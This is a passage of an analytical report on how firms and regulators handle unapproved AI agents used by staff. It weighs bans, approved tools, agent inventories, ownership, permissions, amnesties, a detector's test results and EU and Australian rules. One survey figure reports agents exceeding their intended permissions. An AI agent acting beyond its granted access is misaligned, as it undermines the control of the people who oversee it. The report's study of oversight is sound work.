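None of these cases is a controlled test of a reporting line. The closest, the Dodd-Frank study, found no benefit from a new committee or officer. The cases with better results share some conditions that go beyond the organisation chart, listed in the table, and the failures lacked at least one of them. The comparison is loose, because a missing condition is easier to spot once something has gone wrong.

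| Condition | Where it was present and results were better | Where it was missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| News can get past the managers who gain from the risk | Seven banks whose risk officer reported to the board; firms with busy hotlines | Barings, where managers ignored the audit's warning about a profitable trader |
| The people who check have enough rank or authority to make others act | Banks with senior, well-paid risk officers; BP's central safety staff | Possibly the banks that Dodd-Frank forced to create the roles |
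| The people who check don't depend on those they check for pay or promotion | BP's safety staff, who had their own line to the chief executive | Boeing, where managers could still affect certifying engineers' pay |
| Their goal is to prevent harm | BP, which also tied bonuses to safety for a time | Banks whose risk officers aimed to raise risk-adjusted returns |
| Directors give the subject regular time | Banks whose risk committees met about seven times a year or more | Banks whose risk committees met only a few times a year |
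| One named person is responsible for each activity | Banks that listed their models with an owner for each, though nobody has shown that this cut losses | Barings, where no manager accepted responsibility for Leeson |
| Somebody records the problem where the work happens | Firms whose employees used the hotline often | Boeing, where nobody recorded the removal of the bolts |

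## What are firms and regulators doing about agents, and is it working?

Firms respond to unapproved agents by banning agents, offering approved ones, keeping lists of the agents in use, restricting what agents can access, inviting staff to disclose the ones they use, or searching for them with software. The evidence on whether these measures work is thin. Most of it concerns chatbots, and much of it comes from companies that sell products to address the problem. No study seems to have compared similar firms that did and didn't adopt a measure.

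### Bans

Roughly one in four organisations first responded to generative AI by banning it, according to *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, an article from the risk-management company DNV. A ban can be just a written rule, or it can also include filters that block AI services on the firm's network and laptops. People arguing about whether bans work often ignore this difference.

Only one of the 27 Australian infrastructure operators that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied reported no shadow AI, and it had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. A few others blocked particular tools or waited until they had an approved one to offer. All of them blocked the Chinese model DeepSeek after the government advised it.

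The operator that blocked early is weak evidence that bans can work, because its filters cover only its own equipment. A manager there could honestly report no shadow AI while staff used it on their phones. Interviewees at several other operators expected staff to get around blocks this way and preferred to monitor use they could see. One pointed out that employees can always photograph their screens.

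Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, modelled five levels of governance for personal AI accounts used at work and concluded that a ban leaves risk close to its starting level. Their model counts how many of seven kinds of security control a firm runs, such as web filters and software that stops confidential files from leaving. It then calculates a gap, the share of the protection in standard AI-risk frameworks that the firm can't enforce. With c kinds of control running,

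gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × c/7)

The 0.77 comes from assuming that the frameworks cover about nine-tenths of the risks on paper, but that only a quarter of this coverage holds when employees use their own accounts.

| Level | What the firm has | Controls running (c) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ban | 0 | 0.77 |
| 2 | Informal guidance and limited scanning for sensitive data | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Approved tools, training, and controls on data and websites | 3 | 0.47 |
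| 4 | Named people accountable, and controls on identities and cloud services | 6 | 0.18 |
| 5 | All of these, with continuous monitoring | 7 | 0.08 |

The result about bans follows from how Bello and Hastings set up the model. They define level 1 as a ban with no technical controls, so c is zero and the gap stays at 0.77. The formula would give the same gap for a firm with no ban and no controls. If the firm enforced its ban with a web filter, the gap would fall to 0.67. The model also doesn't lower the gap for employees who obey the ban once they know about it.

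Bello and Hastings chose the model's parameters themselves, say it shows the direction of effects but doesn't measure their size, and leave tests on real firms to future work. Canale and Soulis nevertheless cite the result to support the view that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem. That view may well be right, but the model can't confirm it.

Supporters of the same view often cite surveys. An opinion article in TechRadar reports a finding by the software company Software AG that 46% of employees would keep using unapproved tools after a ban. Like the answers described earlier, these are hypothetical. Even at face value, the finding leaves up to 54% who might stop, so it is odd evidence that bans fail.

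### Approved alternatives

A firm can instead buy company accounts for an AI tool, agree data-handling terms with the supplier, and steer staff towards the tool. Many of the Australian operators had done this, most often with Microsoft Copilot, and some restricted public tools only afterwards. Others were still waiting for funding. One interviewee worked in five-year planning cycles, and another said cost was the obstacle to an approved tool.

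Unapproved use shrank at these operators but didn't disappear. At one, people were already used to ChatGPT when the official policy arrived, and kept using it. At another, the IT team told staff who said they preferred ChatGPT or Claude that Copilot could run some of the same models.

One operator had switched off the agent features in its approved tools and left the rest available. This keeps agents out of those tools, but gives workers like the insurance analyst no approved replacement for their own agents. A chatbot that can only draft emails won't produce her Monday spreadsheet.

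In a survey published by the AI company nexos.ai and reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs. If the 33% counts only employees with approved tools, about 17% of all employees had approved tools that fully met their needs.

Health care has the most encouraging figures. Healthcare Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026) quotes Jessica Lamb, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, who says shadow AI is "much less of a problem now" because most health organisations have an approved model and clearer rules. Lamb knows many such organisations, but they are her firm's clients, and she gave no figures. The article also reports a survey of more than 500 health workers by Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to hospitals. In it, 17% admitted using unauthorised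 AI, and a third said their workplace lacked approved tools they wanted.

According to figures from the network-security company Netskope, cited in a Cognetryx blog post, the use of personal AI accounts at work fell from 82% to 32% in a year as health organisations introduced managed AI tools. If these are shares of AI users, the number of people using personal accounts may hardly have changed. For example, if the number of AI users grew from 1,000 to 2,500, the number using personal accounts would have fallen only from 820 to 800. In that case, approved tools would have attracted many new users without replacing many personal accounts.

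CultureAI's *Rolling out AI scribes safely across a 40-clinic healthcare group* describes a private health-care group in the United Kingdom with 4,200 staff. CultureAI's software warned clinicians when they were about to share patient data, and the group then approved an AI tool for taking notes. CultureAI reports a drop in identifiable patient data reaching public AI tools. It doesn't name the customer, and it chose which customer to write about. The measure is good, though, because it tracks the harm the group wanted to prevent instead of the number of people breaking a rule.

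### The claim that approved tools cut unauthorised use by 89%

A director at the cyber-insurance company Resilience writes in TechRadar that "one healthcare system" replaced its AI ban with approved tools and saw unauthorised use fall by 89%. The article doesn't name the healthcare system or give a source, so the claim can't be traced further. People often repeat the 89% figure, usually as if it were a general result of providing approved tools.

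Even if the figure is accurate, its meaning depends on how the hospital counted. Suppose 1,000 staff used ChatGPT through personal accounts, and 890 of them switched to company ChatGPT accounts that the hospital bought. Unauthorised use would fall by 89%, although everyone would still be doing the same work with the same tool. The hospital would have gained real control over its data, but the drop wouldn't show that staff give up tools they like when their employer approves a different one.

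### The claim that heavier governance produces more shadow AI

Another popular claim is that firms with heavier AI governance end up with more shadow AI. People attribute it to interviews that MIT's Center for Information Systems Research held with 17 leaders, but the study has not been found.

*Bring Your Own AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, is the closest published work from the centre. It draws on research with more than 70 data and technology executives at 50 organisations between late 2023 and August 2024. It argues that leaders should guide employees' use of AI instead of banning it, which is a different claim because guidance is itself a form of governance.

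In one survey, though, front-line workers at organisations with mature AI governance are 30% less likely to use shadow AI at least once a week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*. If 20% of workers elsewhere did so, the figure at organisations with mature governance would be 14%. Workers at stricter organisations may be less willing to admit using shadow AI, and "mature" governance probably includes having approved tools.

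Both claims could be true of different firms. A firm with a twelve-page request form and a four-month wait could be pushing people towards their own tools, while one with a short list of approved tools and regular training could be drawing them away. PYMNTS's *How to Manage Risks When Employees Use AI Secretly for Work* reports, for example, that the animal-health company Zoetis runs practice sessions three times a week, each with over 100 employees. Counting both kinds of firm as having "heavy" governance would reveal little about what governance does.

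### Lists of agents with named owners

An inventory should give each agent an owner who can explain its purpose, notices if it goes wrong, and must hand it over or switch it off when changing jobs. Few firms seem to have got this far. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) found that only 15% of organisations had a defined owner for more than three-quarters of their agents. The most common answer, given by 34%, was that between 26% and 50% of their agents had one. A firm in that range with 200 agents would have at least 100 without a defined owner.

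Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the survey. In the same survey, 43% of organisations also said that more than half of their employees used agents regularly. That is far too high to be consistent with the Ipsos poll described earlier, so many respondents were probably counting chatbots. The ownership figures may therefore cover other AI tools as well as agents.

Firms are better at listing ordinary cloud software than AI tools. According to SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight*, the security company Reco found that organisations had authorised 79% of their cloud applications, while 80% of the AI tools employees used were ungoverned. Reco's count of AI tools included browser extensions and MCP servers, which employees can add without buying anything.

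ManageEngine, which sells IT-management software, surveyed more than 700 IT decision-makers and employees in the United States and Canada. Of the decision-makers, 91% said their organisation had AI policies, but only 54% said it had clear, enforced policies and actively monitored for unauthorised use, according to APMdigest.

Software can fill in part of an inventory, but somebody has to interpret the results. When Canale and Soulis ran their detector on one author's computer, it reported traces of three AI tools that were no longer installed. With administrator rights, it also reported two background services as active, although they run whether or not anyone is using the application. A firm that added up such results would overstate how many agents its staff use, and it might miss home-made agents entirely. Asking the person named as owner would settle most of these doubts.

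No study has measured whether inventories reduce harm from agents.

### Who owns the risk

The analyst who uses an agent can be its owner, but somebody senior also has to be responsible for agent risk across the whole firm, and it is often unclear who that is. Ivanti, which sells IT management software, surveyed 3,900 employees in six countries. According to The Executive Brief's *42% of leaders hide AI use*, 85% said each agent had an owner, but only 42% said ownership was clear. A listed owner may have changed jobs or never agreed to be responsible.

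For the Australian interviews, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues looked for people responsible for their organisation's response to AI risk. Of the 32 interviewees, 18 were executives or senior managers, seven led digital, data or AI work, and only one held a post in security and risk. This suggests that the people in charge of introducing AI often manage its risks too. But the researchers recruited through professional networks, and some of the senior managers may have run security teams, so the sample doesn't show how firms in general divide the work.

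Responsibility is also split among several departments. These operators discovered unapproved use through security software such as Microsoft Defender and CrowdStrike. The IT budget has to cover an approved alternative, and legal or compliance staff usually set the rules on customer data. Some operators asked department heads to discuss AI use with their own teams. At the insurance company, security could find the analyst's agent, legal could object to it and IT could offer a replacement, while each assumed another department was dealing with her.

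A chief AI officer could bring these pieces together, but may also have a target for increasing AI use. Bank risk officers who promised better returns and oversaw an increase in derivatives were in a similar position. There seem to be no reliable figures on whom the people responsible for agent risk report to. When the security chief is responsible, he or she often reports to the head of IT, which creates the conflict of interest described earlier.

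Senior owners may also hide their own AI use. In Ivanti's survey, 42% of leaders did so, compared with 23% of other employees. Of the leaders who hid it, 52% gave a "secret advantage" as a reason.

### Separate identities and limited permissions

The firm could give the analyst's agent its own account, with access to one mail folder and one spreadsheet, instead of letting it sign in as her. An administrator could then see in the logs what the agent did and switch it off without locking her out of her email.

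This works only for agents the firm knows about. Limiting what employees can open also limits the agents the firm doesn't know about, because they share their users' access. Bello and Hastings make a similar point about personal AI accounts. Permission controls don't apply to those accounts, but they reduce the sensitive information that anyone can copy into them. If the analyst could open only this year's claims, her unapproved agent couldn't read the previous nine years.

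Firms' limits on agents often fail. In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations said that agents exceeded their intended permissions occasionally or sometimes, and 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent. An agent normally can't open a file the system has locked, so much of this was probably access that somebody had granted by mistake. Detecting and responding to incidents took five hours or longer at 58% of organisations. This is far shorter than the delays in the public cases described earlier, probably because respondents could report only incidents they had found.

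An agent can work out confidential information even under tight permissions. One Australian interviewee described AI analysis that revealed a colleague's pay using only data the user was allowed to see. For instance, if one file gives the total pay of a five-person team and other files give the pay of four members, subtraction gives the fifth. A person could do the same, but an agent that reads every available file is much more likely to combine the numbers.

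Some researchers propose giving agents identifiers, so that any system they contact can tell which agent it is and who is responsible for it. Canale and Soulis note that such schemes depend on agents identifying themselves. A commercial agent could do this by default, but an employee's home-made script would do so only if its author thought to add that feature.

### Amnesties

In an amnesty, a firm promises not to punish employees who report their unapproved tools by a certain date. Digital Health Insights suggests one for hospitals, where staff would also get advice on approved alternatives. It gives no evidence of how many people come forward, and no firm that has tried an amnesty seems to have published a count.

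A firm could estimate how many agents its amnesty missed by comparing the reports with an independent search. Suppose employees report 40 agents, and a later scan of company laptops finds 30, of which 12 had already been reported. Employees had reported 40% of the agents in the scan. If they also reported 40% of all agents, the firm has about 100 (40 ÷ 0.4). It has found 58 of them (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are still unknown.

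Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that an agent's chance of appearing in the scan doesn't depend on whether its user reported it. This is unlikely to be exactly true, since well-known products on company laptops are probably both easier to detect and more likely to be reported. The real total would then be higher than 100. The scan would also miss agents that run only on personal laptops or in the cloud, so the estimate wouldn't cover them properly.

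### Searching employees' machines

The hourly detector described earlier, which Canale and Soulis call Agent Detector, is free and checks both how a program behaves and which outside service it contacts.

They tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, small programs that leave the same traces as real agents without doing real work. They also ran nine harmless programs, three of which behaved just like agents but contacted a service with no AI. They repeated everything five times and counted a program as detected if the detector flagged it in most runs. For comparison, they also searched for known product names and applied the two behaviour-only rules mentioned earlier.

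| Method | Synthetic agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Known product names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of common scripting programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The search for product names found nothing because home-made agents have no product name. The behaviour rules also flagged an ordinary software installation, so in a large firm they would overwhelm the security team with false alarms.

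Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it would do in a firm. The detector missed two of the agents in two out of five runs. Because the test included only 12 agents, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%. Canale and Soulis also used some of these test programs to correct earlier mistakes in the detector. They scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, when its traces were freshest.

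A separate test of timing used an agent that connected to its model for a few seconds at a time. Of 40 scans run at random moments, 15 caught it. The detector also misses agents that run very briefly or in places it doesn't check.

Suppose the analyst's agent ran on her laptop for ten minutes every Monday morning. A scan at a random moment in that hour would overlap with it one week in six. If the scan then caught the agent about one time in three, it would find the agent in about 6% of weeks and take roughly 11 weeks to have an even chance of finding it.

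A scan at a fixed time could do much better or much worse. In the main test, whether scans caught the intermittent agent depended on how their schedule lined up with the agent's. If the analyst's agent always ran from 7:00 to 7:10, a scan at five past each hour would have a chance to catch it every Monday, while one at half past would never find it. A firm can avoid this by varying the time of its scans.

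Canale and Soulis chose to inform users instead of blocking agents. When the detector finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice about the firm's policy. The employee must acknowledge the notice, and it returns as long as the agent remains. They argue that blocking pushes employees to use agents where the firm can't see them. The notice also appears for approved tools, which could annoy the people who use them. No one has tested whether it changes what employees do, and Canale and Soulis propose a trial in a real firm as the next step.

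Most of the Australian operators already monitor AI use, mainly with software that detects people visiting AI sites or uploading data. One recorded more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Reading that many would take a lot of time, and the total doesn't show how many were serious.

### What regulators require

European privacy law limits how a firm can search for unapproved agents. Canale and Soulis explain that an hourly record of who is running an agent amounts to a timeline of when each person works with it. Under the EU's data protection law, the firm needs a legal basis for collecting this data, must collect only what is necessary, and must tell employees. It should also expect to formally assess the risks to them. In France, a firm with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before introducing a tool that can monitor staff. These steps protect employees but delay the first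 scan.

The EU's AI Act requires firms that use high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or price life and health insurance for individuals, to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell affected workers about it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Some sources still give the old date of August 2026.

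The same amendment softened a duty that applies to ordinary AI use too. From February 2025, firms had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". Canale and Soulis argue that a notice explaining the firm's policy would count towards this duty but not satisfy it alone.

The analyst's spreadsheet of claims totals is probably not a high-risk use. Having her agent score applicants for health insurance could be, but it isn't clear that her employer would then have the Act's duties. The Act places them on whoever uses a system "under its authority", and an insurer could argue that an agent it never approved wasn't under its authority. Canale and Soulis leave this open. Accepting the insurer's argument would give firms a reason not to look for agents, while rejecting it would make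 them responsible for systems they may have had no way of finding.

Australia's rules for critical infrastructure don't mention particular technologies. They require operators to register their assets, report cyber incidents and manage risks, including those from suppliers, through a formal programme. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues argue that shadow AI undermines these duties because it often leaves no record. After an incident, an operator might be unable to show which data an AI tool had used or who had relied on its output, even if its paperwork was complete.

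Financial supervisors have done little about agents specifically. The guidance on models that American bank supervisors issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI. Regulators also rarely publish measurements of how firms govern AI. One exception is the Australian securities regulator's review *Beware the gap* (2024), which warned of AI governance falling behind adoption at financial firms, but it came before office agents were common. A similar review today could compare each firm's list of agents with a search of its systems, which would give the first outside measurement of how many agents firms don't know they have.
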